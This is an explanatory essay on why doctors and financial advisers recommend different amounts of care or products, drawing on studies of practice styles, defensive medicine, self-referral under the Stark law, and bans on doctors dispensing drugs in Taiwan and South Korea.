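Doctors who work in the same town, for the same fees, often treat similar patients quite differently. Researchers use the term "practice style" for a doctor's stable tendency to treat more or less intensively than colleagues. They usually measure it by calculating how often each doctor would perform a procedure such as a caesarean if all the doctors had the same mix of patients. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* cites work by Andrew Epstein and Sean Nicholson in which caesarean rates varied twice as much within regions as between them.

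These rates don't show why the doctors differ. An obstetrician may perform many caesareans because she believes in them, needs the money, fears a lawsuit, or can't tell which babies are in danger. If she believes each operation is best for the patient, she isn't inducing demand in McGuire's sense, even if she is wrong.

### The same patients, put to 1,500 doctors

In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) studied what doctors believe by describing the same patients to 598 American cardiologists and 967 primary care doctors. They then compared the doctors' answers with Medicare spending in each doctor's region.

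Patient A had a stable condition, and the doctors said how soon he should come back. In the cardiologists' version, he had well-controlled chest pain, for which the guidelines of the time recommended a visit every 4 to 12 months. About a fifth of the cardiologists wanted to see him more often than that.

Patients B and C, aged 75 and 85, had the most severe grade of heart failure. They were already taking as much medication as could help them, and up to half of such patients die within a year. The guidelines advised against a defibrillator for Patient B and against any further intervention for Patient C, but recommended talking to both about palliative care, which aims at comfort. The table shows the share of cardiologists who would recommend each option at least most of the time.

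| Option | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | 62% | not offered |
| Pacemaker | 45% | 14% |
| Intensive care | not offered | 18% |
| Talk about palliative care | 29% | 44% |

Medicare refuses to pay for a defibrillator in patients like B, so the 62% are hard to explain by greed.

Cutler and colleagues used "cowboy" for a cardiologist who would recommend at least one intensive treatment for both Patient B and Patient C most of the time, and "comforter" for one who would usually discuss palliative care with both. They classified primary care doctors, who didn't see Patient B, by their answers on Patient C alone. About a quarter of all the doctors were cowboys, 37% were comforters, and a few were both.

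In a separate survey of Medicare patients, 73% said they would like a heart test even if their doctor thought it unnecessary. But only 8% wanted aggressive treatment at the end of life, and 48% preferred care focused on comfort.

Across 74 regions, the shares of doctors classed as cowboys and comforters accounted for 36% of the variation in spending during patients' last two years of life. Adding the share of doctors who scheduled unusually frequent or infrequent visits raised this to 62%. Patients' preferences accounted for 20% on their own, but added very little once the model included the doctors' answers. Regions where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher spent about 12% more.

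The extra spending doesn't seem to have improved care. Among 560,000 heart attack patients, treatment cost more in regions with more cowboys, but patients there were no more likely to survive the year. If cowboys were more skilled at intensive treatment, their patients should have done better.

Cutler and colleagues then calculated what would happen if there were no cowboys, every doctor was a comforter, and everyone followed the guidelines on return visits. Medicare's end-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35%, and its spending on heart attack patients by 12%. Total spending would fall by up to 12%. They attribute these shares of spending to beliefs that neither clinical evidence nor patients' preferences can justify, but admit the calculation is conjectural.

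"Beliefs" here means whatever the motives measured in the survey don't explain. Only 9% of doctors said they had recently intervened because of their practice's financial incentives, but others may have done so without admitting it. The answers may also reflect local conditions. A cardiologist with empty appointments may sincerely say that Patient A should return in two months, for the same reasons that make care supply-sensitive.

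### Habit or surroundings

Doctors' practice style depends partly on where they work. David Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed cardiologists who moved between regions and measured how often they threaded a catheter into a patient's heart after a heart attack. For every percentage point by which the new region's rate differed from the old one's, a cardiologist's own rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The whole change came within the first year.

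Most of a cardiologist's style therefore seems to come from the workplace. Doctors who were learning from experience would change more gradually, so the sudden shift was probably caused more by equipment, hospital routines and colleagues' expectations. The shift was larger than the 40% that Badinski and colleagues found for doctors of all kinds, which fits cardiologists' dependence on hospital equipment.

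### Skill and thresholds

Doctors with identical values may also differ because some are better at diagnosis. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who read chest x-rays for pneumonia in American veterans' hospitals, where doctors earn a salary. The hospitals assign patients to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist should see about the same number of true cases.

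Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists report as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia diagnosed | 60 | 100 |
| Correct diagnoses | 45 | 40 |
| False alarms | 15 | 60 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 10 |

If Radiologist 2 were just as skilled but more cautious, and so diagnosed pneumonia more readily, he would have more false alarms but fewer missed cases. He has more of both, so he must be worse at reading x-rays.

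Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found this pattern in the real data. They argue that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure of their readings sensibly lower their threshold for diagnosing it. They estimated that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses, and that training radiologists would do more good than imposing one threshold on everyone. A less skilled radiologist who had to use a more skilled one's threshold would miss even more cases.

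Currie and Macleod (2018) similarly conclude that doctors whose treatment decisions respond more to the patient's condition get better results, and that better diagnosis would reduce intensive procedures among patients who don't need them.

### Advisers who buy what they sell

It is easier to test whether financial advisers believe their own advice than whether doctors do, because an adviser can buy the same product as the client. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) uses records from two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, including the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers and those of nearly 500,000 clients. Many of the advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, so one might naturally suspect them of selling clients expensive funds while buying cheap ones for themselves.

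They didn't:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual fund fees | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share in passive funds, such as index funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Return relative to passive benchmarks, per year | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The returns are net of all fees, and the advisers' figure includes the commissions they earned on their own purchases. Without those commissions, the advisers would have done worse than their clients.

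To check whether clients had chosen advisers who already shared their tastes, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or left. The firm passed most of these clients on to a new adviser as a group. Before the switch, about 1% of a client's purchases matched those of the future adviser. Afterwards the overlap more than quadrupled, so advisers evidently influenced what clients bought.

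More than 400 advisers left the industry during the study, and they went on buying actively managed funds that were just as expensive for their type. This suggests that advisers don't hold bad funds merely to tell clients they own them too, since they would have no reason to do so after leaving. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more per year by copying their clients' portfolios, since the funds they bought only for themselves were even worse.

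In *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, though beliefs explained most of the differences in what advisers earned.

### Fear of being sued

Doctors can also recommend too much for fear of being sued. Ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid a lawsuit is called defensive medicine, and it can be inducement, unlike an honest mistake. Malpractice insurance covers the damages, but Kessler (2005) points out in *The Medical Liability System* that it doesn't cover the lost time, the unpleasantness or the harm to a doctor's reputation.

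Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared American states that had limited malpractice awards, for instance by capping damages, with states that hadn't. They used data on all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by 24% over this period in states without such reforms, and by 17% in states whose reforms took effect between 1985 and 1987. The share of patients who died within a year fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 4.5 and 4.2 percentage points respectively.

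After adjusting for other differences, Kessler and McClellan estimated that the reforms cut spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Kessler put the cost of the extra care that doctors gave under greater legal pressure at over $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year. As a check, they looked at laws that shortened the time limit for suing, which should hardly matter for elderly heart patients, and found no effect. Their later paper, *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (2002), found that legal pressure influenced diagnosis more than treatment, as expected if doctors who fear lawsuits mostly order tests.

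These savings may not be real. Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* reports that the effect of the 1980s damage caps shrinks to nearly zero when more control variables are added. In nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005, hospital spending didn't change significantly, and Medicare's spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%. One possible reason is that the threat of a lawsuit also discourages doctors from performing risky procedures, including profitable ones that the patient doesn't need.

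A damage cap only makes lawsuits less expensive, whereas some patients in the American military health system can't sue at all. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* summarises a study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, who found that removing the possibility of a lawsuit reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%. This is probably the better estimate of how much defensive medicine there is, at least in hospitals, but it is too small to explain much of the difference between doctors. In the survey by Cutler and colleagues, 39% of doctors said they had intervened because of malpractice concerns, but these doctors were not significantly more likely than the others to be cowboys.

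Fear of lawsuits may also affect how doctors present a choice. To protect themselves, doctors often leave the decision to the patient. *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision‐Making*, a 2025 experiment, found that whether doctors did this affected people's willingness to have a CT scan of little value.

### Why sincere belief is hard to correct

Cutler and colleagues describe the doctor's choice in a way that shows what pay can and can't do. Let x be the amount of care, s′(x) the true health gain from the last unit of it, and λ the smallest gain for which the doctor thinks that unit worth providing. The gain shrinks as the doctor moves on to patients who need the treatment less, and an accurate doctor stops where

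s′(x) = λ

A generous fee lowers λ, so the doctor treats more people. A doctor who overrates the treatment sees a larger gain, g′(x), and stops where

g′(x) = λ

This doctor also treats too many people, and may harm those least likely to benefit while expecting to help them. In insurance claims, this overtreatment looks the same as overtreatment for financial gain.

An insurer could cut the fee until the optimistic doctor stopped at the right point, but the same cut would make an accurate doctor stop too early. This is one reason Currie and Macleod warn against assuming that adjusting prices will lead doctors to the right decisions. Conscience doesn't prevent the excess either, because the optimistic doctor believes the treatment is right for the patient.

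Disclosure has a similar weakness, because an adviser who has to reveal a commission can truthfully add that he owns the fund himself, which may make the client trust him more. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that aligning advisers' interests with their clients' wouldn't change the advice of those who already invest their own money the same way. They suggest better education or screening of advisers instead, but a regulator would then have to decide what counts as good advice.

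Experience often fails to correct such beliefs, because doctors get the credit when a patient recovers and can say they did everything possible when a patient gets worse. In the early 1980s, American urologists in different places held different theories about the benefits of surgery for an enlarged prostate, and patients mostly went along with them. According to *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, studies later that decade showed that incontinence and sexual problems after the operation were much more common than doctors had realised.

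Guidelines alone are often not enough even when the evidence exists, as the cardiologists' answers about Patient B show. Feedback does somewhat better. In *Audit and Feedback*, a review of trials, Noah Ivers and colleagues (2012) found that telling professionals how their practice compared with a standard typically raised compliance by about 4 percentage points, though results varied widely. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested a blunter version with American primary care doctors, telling each one in a monthly email whether he or she was a "top performer" at avoiding antibiotics for infections they don't help. Needless prescribing fell from 20% to 4% of visits, but it also fell from 24% to 13% in the comparison group, so the emails accounted for a drop of about 5 points. Few of these doctors probably believed that antibiotics cure colds, so feedback may do less for a cardiologist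 who thinks the guideline is wrong.

Where doctors train seems to matter less than one might expect. Epstein and Nicholson found that residency programmes accounted for no more than 4% of the variation between obstetricians' caesarean rates.

### Do experts believe what pays?

The sincere beliefs in these studies mostly favour doing more and charging more, so experts may hold them because they are profitable. An adviser who sells expensive funds all day might come to believe in them.

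The Canadian records don't support this version of the argument. Some advisers had been clients of the firms before they began advising, and they were already chasing past returns and buying expensive funds. Their habits stayed much the same throughout their careers. But money could still determine who becomes an adviser and who lasts, filling the market with people who sincerely give profitable advice. Someone who believes in index funds would find it hard to live on commissions, and advisers who held expensive funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

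Experts in other trades do treat themselves differently. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson's finding that estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. Pharmacists are less likely than other shoppers to buy branded products when a cheaper equivalent is available. Johnson and Rehavi found that physicians have fewer caesareans than similar women. In these cases, the experts seem to know better than to follow the advice or buy the products that clients usually get.

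The evidence on doctors' beliefs is mixed. Doctors with more patients on capitation were no less likely to be cowboys. Doctors in one- or two-doctor practices were about 10 percentage points more likely to be cowboys than those in group practices. Doctors in these small practices probably keep more of what they bill, but they also have fewer colleagues to tell them they are wrong.

These comparisons could also miss a belief that nearly all doctors share. If decades of fee-for-service payment had led American doctors in general to overrate procedures, a study of differences between doctors would not detect it. A better test would be to ask the same doctors about the same patients before and after a large change in fees.

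## Does it help to stop doctors referring patients to businesses they own?

A doctor buying a scanner comes close to this test, because the doctor goes on seeing much the same patients but now earns money from every scan. Regulators use the term self-referral for doctors sending patients to a service in which they have a financial interest. American law forbids much of it for Medicare patients but allows a good deal of it inside doctors' own practices.

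### The studies behind the ban

The early studies compared doctors who owned a facility with doctors who didn't. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Financial Arrangements Between Physicians and Health Care Businesses* (1989) found that 12% of the doctors who billed Medicare had a stake in a business they sent patients to. Patients of doctors who had invested in laboratories received 45% more laboratory tests than Medicare patients in general, which cost Medicare an extra $28 million in 1987. But patients whose doctors had invested in medical equipment suppliers received no more equipment than anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Referrals by Doctors to Own Medical Labs Stir Ethics Questions* pointed out that the report did not call the extra tests unnecessary.

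In 1990, Bruce Hillman and colleagues compared private insurance claims for patients with the same complaint, such as low back pain or a respiratory infection. Doctors with imaging equipment in their offices used imaging at least four times as often as doctors who sent patients to radiologists. A later review of five such studies, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, found ratios between 1.6 and 4.5. Jean Mitchell and Elton Scott found a smaller difference in physiotherapy. Patients at Florida clinics owned by referring doctors made about 40% more visits than patients at other clinics.

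Florida had also collected the names of doctors who had invested in imaging centres. *Referrals to Physician-Owned Imaging Facilities Warrant HCFA's Scrutiny* (1994), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, matched those names to Medicare claims from 1990. It compared 2,395 investors with 13,762 other doctors, allowing for specialty. It also compared doctors who did most of their imaging within their own practice with doctors who mostly sent patients elsewhere. For each comparison, the table shows how many times as many scans the doctors with a financial interest ordered.

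| Type of imaging | Investors in an outside centre | Doctors with imaging in their own practice |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 1.5 | about 3 |
| CT | 1.3 | about 2 |
| Echocardiogram (heart ultrasound) | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Other ultrasound | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Simple x-ray | about 1 | about 2 |

These comparisons can't show that ownership caused the extra scans, because a doctor who already orders many scans has more reason to buy a scanner. Studies that count surgeons have the same weakness.

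### How the Stark law works

In 1989 Congress banned doctors from referring Medicare patients to laboratories in which they had invested, and in 1993 it extended the ban to ten more types of service. The law is known as the Stark Law, after Pete Stark, the congressman who championed it.

Suppose a doctor owns a tenth of an imaging centre and sends a Medicare patient there for an MRI. Under the law, this is a referral, a term that includes any request for a service or any care plan that involves it, but not work the doctor does personally. The doctor also has a financial relationship with the centre, which can be an ownership or investment interest, or a compensation arrangement (O'Sullivan, 2004, *Physician Self-Referral ("Stark I and II")*). A consulting fee or a lease would therefore count too, as would a stake owned by the doctor's spouse.

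The law covers only "designated health services", which include MRI scans, laboratory tests, radiotherapy, physiotherapy, medical equipment, home health care, outpatient drugs and hospital care. Unless one of the law's exceptions applies, the doctor may not refer the patient and the centre may not bill Medicare for the scan.

A referral can break the law even if the patient needed the scan and the doctor wasn't thinking about money. Lawyers call this strict liability. The centre has to return any Medicare payment for the scan, even if the violation was an honest mistake about a lease. The government can fine offenders only if they knew, or should have known, about the violation. The original law set fines of up to $15,000 per service, or $100,000 for a scheme to get around the ban, and inflation adjustments have since roughly doubled both amounts. The government can also exclude offenders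 from Medicare.

Under strict liability, nobody has to prove what the doctor believed was best for the patient, as researchers must to show inducement under McGuire's definition. But the law also forbids some referrals that would have been good for the patient.

The older Anti-Kickback Statute does depend on intent. It prohibits anyone, including drug companies and equipment suppliers, from "knowingly and willfully" offering, paying, asking for or accepting anything of value in return for referrals for any service paid for by Medicare or Medicaid. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that a payment is illegal even if encouraging referrals was only one of its purposes. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the maximum criminal penalty at the time was five years in prison and a $25,000 fine, and Congress has since raised it to ten years and $100,000. Even so, a prosecutor would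 find it hard to show that a dividend from an imaging centre is a kickback, because the doctor can call it a return on an investment.

### The exception for a doctor's own practice

The largest gap in the Stark law is the exception for in-office ancillary services. A practice may provide a designated service to its own patients if it bills for the service and its doctors, or staff they supervise, carry it out, usually in the same building as the practice or another it uses for such services. The exception lets a doctor x-ray a patient's wrist on the spot instead of sending the patient across town.

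Critics object that the exemption for group practices also covers MRI scanners and radiotherapy machines, which give a doctor the same reason to over-recommend as a share in an outside centre does. The incentive may even be stronger, because the practice keeps the whole profit. In the Florida figures, doctors with imaging in their own practice also differed more from their peers than outside investors did. Before the wider ban took effect, GAO warned that joint ventures might reorganise as exempt group practices.

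The exception became more important over time. GAO's *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012) counted about 380,000 self-referred MRI scans in doctors' offices in 2004 and 700,000 in 2010. Other MRI scans outside hospitals increased by only 12%. Self-referred CT scans doubled to about 1.45 million. The ban may still have stopped many referrals to outside centres, and the Congressional Budget Office predicted that the 1993 restrictions would save Medicare $350 million over four years. But neither that forecast nor comparisons of owners with other doctors show how much the law saved.

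### The same doctors, before and after

To separate the effect of ownership from the habits of doctors who become owners, GAO followed doctors who started to self-refer after they bought or leased equipment or joined a practice that already had it. GAO's *Higher Use of Costly Prostate Cancer Treatment by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2013) did the same for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), which shapes beams of radiation to fit the tumour.

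| Doctors | MRI scans ordered per doctor, 2008 | MRI scans ordered per doctor, 2010 | Share of prostate cancer patients sent for IMRT, diagnosed 2007 | Share sent for IMRT, diagnosed 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began to self-refer | 25.1 | 42.0 | 37% | 54% |
| Never self-referred | 20.6 | 19.2 | 31% | 33% |
| Self-referred throughout | 47.0 | 45.4 | 56% | 53% |

The doctors who started to self-refer ordered 67% more MRI scans two years later, while the other groups ordered slightly fewer. That figure overstates the effect of money, because some of these doctors had moved to busier practices or ones with different patients. Among those who stayed in the same practice, MRI referrals rose by 21% and CT referrals by 14%. These are better estimates, though a doctor might buy a scanner because he expects to need it more.

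GAO estimated that self-referring doctors ordered more than 400,000 extra scans in 2010, costing Medicare $109 million. That was under 3% of the $4.2 billion billed for MRI and CT under Medicare's physician fee schedule. The estimate assumes that self-referring doctors would otherwise have ordered scans at the same rate as others of their specialty and practice size, so it again relies on comparing two different groups of doctors. The self-referring doctors' patients don't seem to have been sicker, and were slightly healthier by Medicare's measure of expected costs.

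GAO asked Medicare to mark self-referred scans on its claims and to pay less when the same doctor orders and performs a scan. The health department rejected both ideas. It argued that doctors might order more scans to make up for the lower fee (a volume offset), and that a group could avoid the cut by having one doctor order the scan and another perform it.

In the prostate results, the type of treatment changed more than the number of patients treated. The share of patients sent for IMRT rose by 17 percentage points among urologists and their colleagues after they began to self-refer, and by 2 points among doctors who never did. Self-referring doctors used less surgery and half as much brachytherapy, in which a doctor implants radioactive sources in the prostate. For men diagnosed in 2005, a course of IMRT cost Medicare about $31,600, while surgery or brachytherapy cost about $17,000. If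 each additional IMRT patient would otherwise have had one of these cheaper treatments, the 15-point difference adds roughly $220,000 to Medicare's costs for every 100 patients.

Nearly all the growth in self-referred IMRT came from groups consisting mainly of urologists. Self-referring doctors in groups with many specialties sent 36% of their patients for IMRT, hardly more than doctors who didn't self-refer. In New York, where GAO had details of patients' tumours, self-referring doctors were 91% more likely to choose IMRT for low-risk cancer but only 33% more likely for high-risk cancer. The financial interest seems to have influenced doctors most when they had the most freedom to choose a treatment.

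The American Urological Association objected that the total number of IMRT sessions had stayed flat since 2007, so patients had just moved from hospitals to doctors' offices. GAO replied that new prostate cancer diagnoses had fallen by about a fifth, so a larger share of patients must have been getting IMRT. This is a good answer, though the national share rose only from 34% to 37%.

Mitchell published a similar study later in 2013, comparing 35 urology groups that acquired IMRT with 35 matched groups that didn't. According to NEJM Journal Watch, IMRT use rose from 13.1% to 32.3% among the owners and from 14.3% to 15.6% among the others. The owners' rise was 17.9 percentage points larger, close to GAO's result even though the two studies found different starting rates. In a second comparison, IMRT use at 11 urology groups rose from 9% to 42% after they acquired the equipment, but stayed at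 8% among urologists at 11 leading cancer centres.

The professional society of radiation oncologists, who compete with these urologists, paid for Mitchell's study. Imaging Technology News (2013) reported that a urologists' association called the data flawed. GAO's results make it unlikely that the funding explains the finding. More importantly, Mitchell didn't assess whether the treatment was appropriate for each patient. IMRT, surgery and brachytherapy have different side effects, but doctors often consider them equally suitable for low-risk cancer, so a patient could reasonably choose any of them. The studies show that ownership changed what doctors recommended, but the doctors may have been sincere, since a urologist who has just invested in a radiotherapy machine may come to think more highly of radiotherapy.

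### Cardiologists who diagnose and treat

Many doctors can profit from their own diagnosis without owning a separate business. NBER's *Cost Effects of Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment* (2007) summarises a study by Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler of Medicare patients with coronary artery disease. Some were diagnosed by an interventional cardiologist, who can also perform angioplasty (opening a blocked artery with a small balloon). Others were diagnosed by a cardiologist who would have to refer them to someone else for the procedure.

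Patients with an interventional cardiologist cost about 10% more and did no better on average. They had more angioplasties, but some of these patients would otherwise have had bypass surgery, which is much more expensive, so the shift towards angioplasty on its own reduced spending by about 2%. It also led to slightly worse outcomes. Spending was higher overall because patients with an interventional cardiologist cost more even when they had the same procedure as other patients.

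The study also found that patients who went on to have bypass surgery were much less likely to die if an interventional cardiologist had diagnosed them, perhaps because these cardiologists are better at choosing who should have the operation or which surgeon should do it. But patients who had neither bypass surgery nor angioplasty were more likely to die when an interventional cardiologist had made the diagnosis. Afendulis and Kessler suggest that interventional cardiologists may be less able, or have less incentive, to look after such patients. Another possibility is that they perform angioplasty on more of the fitter patients, which would leave a frailer group without either procedure.

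A heart surgeon who paid a cardiologist for each referral would be paying an illegal kickback, but a cardiologist who performs the procedure himself may keep the fee. Afendulis and Kessler point out that the two arrangements can have the same effect on advice. They don't recommend banning doctors from both diagnosing and treating, since every doctor does both. They suggest that Medicare could pay interventional cardiologists more for diagnosis and less for treatment, or let doctors pay each other for referrals. Paying less for treatment would resemble the equal markups in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, because the cardiologist would lose less by advising against a procedure.

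### Is self-referral good for patients?

Supporters of self-referral say it is convenient and helps doctors coordinate care. They also argue that an earlier scan can speed up diagnosis, so the patient recovers sooner and the whole illness may cost less. *Imaging Self-Referral Associated With Higher Costs And Limited Impact On Duration* (Hughes, Bhargavan and Sunshine, 2010) tested this last argument on 733,459 episodes of illness among Medicare patients, covering 20 combinations of a medical condition and a type of imaging. The study adjusted for the patient's health, the severity of the illness and the doctor's specialty.

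Illnesses were no shorter when the doctor self-referred for CT, MRI, ultrasound or nuclear scans. Total costs were higher in 13 of the 20 combinations and lower in one, and averaged 4% to 10% more, depending on the type of imaging. With x-rays, however, patients with sinusitis recovered 1.3 days sooner if their doctor self-referred, at an extra cost of $3.92. The researchers worked for the American College of Radiology, whose members lose business to self-referring doctors, but they reported this result in favour of self-referral.

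The difference between x-rays and other scans fits the argument about convenience, because x-rays are usually done during the visit and most advanced scans aren't. In Harvard Gazette's *Economic motivation could underlie some ordering of imaging tests* (2007), the leader of another imaging study reports that fewer than 20% of CT and MRI scans took place on the day the patient saw the referring doctor. MedPAC, cited by GAO, puts the share at under a quarter, and at 8.4% for brain MRIs. A patient who has to come back another day gains little from having the scanner in the same building, although the doctors may still find it easier to share the results.

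This suggests that the exception should cover x-rays and other quick tests but perhaps not MRI or radiotherapy. In his budget for 2014, the president proposed removing certain services from the exception, and the radiation oncologists' society wanted Congress to end it for IMRT. In 2010 Congress had chosen a weaker remedy, requiring doctors who self-refer for MRI, CT and PET scans to tell patients in writing that they can go elsewhere and to list other providers nearby. The requirement didn't cover IMRT.

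Medicare has also relaxed the Stark law. Since 2021 the rules have included exceptions for groups of providers that take joint responsibility for the quality and cost of a patient's care, because doctors in such groups may have less to gain from extra services.

### Hospitals that doctors own

The original Stark law let doctors refer patients to a hospital they had invested in, as long as their share was in the whole hospital and not just one department. The reasoning was that no single referral would much affect a large hospital's profits. This made less sense for small hospitals that specialised in heart surgery or orthopaedics, where a few surgeons could own a large share and supply most of the patients.

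The 2010 Affordable Care Act closed this exception to new hospitals. Hospitals that already had doctors as owners and a Medicare agreement by the end of that year could continue, but they could not increase the doctors' total share or add beds, operating rooms or procedure rooms without permission. Owners also had to tell patients about their stake. In July 2012 there were about 265 such hospitals, less than 5% of American hospitals, according to an industry group cited by GAO. Medicare made expansion easier in 2021 for hospitals that treat many Medicaid patients, then restored the stricter limits in 2023.

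The case for these limits is weaker than the case against self-referred IMRT. Jason Barro, Robert Huckman and Daniel Kessler found that areas where a specialist heart hospital opened later spent less on heart care, without significantly worse outcomes. The new hospitals treated healthier patients and performed more intensive procedures than general hospitals, so some of their patients may have had operations they didn't need. But competition from them may also have made nearby general hospitals more efficient, and a ban on new hospitals would prevent that too.

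## What happened when doctors lost the profit on drugs they prescribed?

In much of East Asia, doctors used to sell the drugs they prescribed, so nearly every prescription was a self-referral. Governments tolerated this partly because it let them keep other medical fees low. Chung and Kim (2005), in *Interest Groups' Influence over Drug Pricing Policy Reform in South Korea*, report that in 1997 the national insurer's fees covered only about 65% of the cost of care. A normal delivery earned the doctor about $33. The government let doctors make up the loss on drugs, under pricing rules that few members of the public understood.

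China's government reduced its subsidies to public hospitals in the 1980s and instead let them add 15% to the price of certain medicines (Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024, *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand*). Other fees stayed very low, and around 2010 a public hospital could charge only 5 to 12 yuan ($0.80 to $1.80) for a diagnosis (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2021, *Physician-Induced Demand: Evidence from China's Drug Price Zero-Markup Policy*).

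### How a markup rewards the prescriber

A percentage markup rewards prescribing expensive drugs as well as prescribing often. With a 15% markup, a Chinese hospital earned 1.5 yuan on a drug that cost it 10 yuan, and 15 yuan on one that cost it 100. The doctors were on salaries, but their bonuses depended on the hospital's revenue.

In South Korea and Taiwan, the insurer paid a set price for each drug, and the clinic or hospital kept the difference if it bought the drug for less. Suppose the insurer pays 100 for either of two equivalent drugs, and the doctor can buy one for 90 and the other for 60. The doctor earns 10 on the first and 40 on the second. Manufacturers could therefore win customers by offering doctors a bigger margin. *Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea* (Kwon, 2003) describes a drug industry that thrived on high margins more than on the quality of its products.

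### Do doctors follow the margin?

Toshiaki Iizuka studied how profit affects prescribing in Japan, where doctors may still sell drugs. *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2013) cites his 2007 finding that doctors who dispense drugs consider a drug's markup when choosing what to prescribe. Iizuka's 2007 study, which covered drugs for high blood pressure, also found that doctors responded more to the patient's cost than to their own profit. In 2012 he found that doctors' profits helped explain why they seldom switched patients to cheaper generic drugs.

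In the Swiss canton of Zurich, where some doctors dispense drugs and others don't, price regulation can make generics more profitable to dispense. *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* found results consistent with dispensing doctors using more generics and more drugs overall. Doctors in the two countries seem to have favored the drugs that earned them more, which meant more generics in Switzerland and fewer in the other country.

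Prescription records don't show what each patient needed or wanted. Two field experiments in China, both published in 2014, avoided this problem by varying whether the doctor could profit from the prescription. In one, Fangwen Lu randomly assigned whether patients were insured and whether they planned to buy the drugs at the doctor's hospital. When doctors expected a share of the money, their prescriptions for insured patients cost 43% more than those for uninsured patients. A considerate doctor might also choose a better, more expensive drug for an insured patient, but would do so wherever the patient planned to buy it. Lu concluded that self-interest explained most of the difference.

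In a study of antibiotic prescriptions, Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Juanjuan Meng varied the doctor's financial incentive, what the doctor was likely to think the patient wanted, and whether the patient gave the doctor a small gift. Doctors overprescribed less when they learned that the patient would fill the prescription elsewhere, and the researchers concluded that money was the main cause of antibiotic abuse. This is stronger evidence than the audit that varied patients' knowledge, because a patient who plans to buy the drug elsewhere presumably still wants it.

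### Taiwan exempts clinics with a pharmacist

In March 1997 Taiwan began banning doctors from dispensing drugs. The ban spread over several years, taking effect in each village once it had enough independent pharmacies. But doctors resisted, and the government let clinics keep selling drugs if they employed a pharmacist. Chen, Gertler and Yang compare this exemption to the Stark law's exception for services within a doctor's own practice.

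A pharmacist costs a clinic roughly the same however many patients it has. If that cost is F and selling drugs adds k in profit per patient, hiring a pharmacist pays off when the clinic has more than F/k patients. Busy clinics therefore had more to gain from hiring one. Of the clinics without a pharmacy when the ban took effect, 38% added one, and these had 68% more visits on average than those that didn't. Pharmacists' average monthly pay tripled from $625 in 1997 to $1,870 in 2001.

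Using insurance claims from 1997 to 2000, Chen, Gertler and Yang compared clinics that the ban affected with those that already had a pharmacy:

| Clinics | Drug spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Never added a pharmacy | −7.1% | −1.8% |
| All those without a pharmacy before the ban | −5.2% | −1.3% |
| All clinics in Taiwan | −1.7% | −0.5% |

The ban didn't apply to young children and elderly patients, and spending on their drugs hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that something else caused the fall. On-site pharmacies didn't seem to benefit patients. People with diabetes or high blood pressure were no more likely to keep taking their medication, and patients had no fewer avoidable complications.

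Doctors who could no longer sell drugs ordered slightly more diagnostic tests. But in the first two cities under the ban, clinics with no pharmacist spent 12% less on drugs, and tests and visits didn't rise significantly. Patients' total bills there didn't fall, because the drug saving was only about 38 cents per visit and the government had raised the consultation fee by about 80 cents to compensate doctors.

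The exemption has lasted. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics*, found that 52% of clinics employed a pharmacist in 2016. Other doctors set up a pharmacy next door and hired someone to run it, and these made up about a third of Taiwan's pharmacies in 2006.

### South Korea's ban and the doctors' strikes

In November 1999, the South Korean government began reimbursing hospitals for what they had actually paid for each drug, which officially removed their profit margin. From July 2000, it also stopped doctors from dispensing drugs to outpatients. Hospitals and clinics could not employ pharmacists to serve outpatients or have a pharmacy on their premises.

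Doctors went on strike in April, June, August and October of 2000. More than 90% of clinics joined one of these strikes, and trainee doctors at teaching hospitals stayed out for over four months. The government exempted injectable drugs and raised doctors' fees five times, by 44% in total. Kim and Ruger (2008) report in *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* that the outpatient consultation fee rose by 72%.

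Their figures show doctors prescribing slightly fewer drugs, but at a higher cost:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients prescribed antibiotics | 49% (2000) | 43% (2001) |
| Drugs prescribed per case | 6.09 (1999) | 5.80 (2001) |
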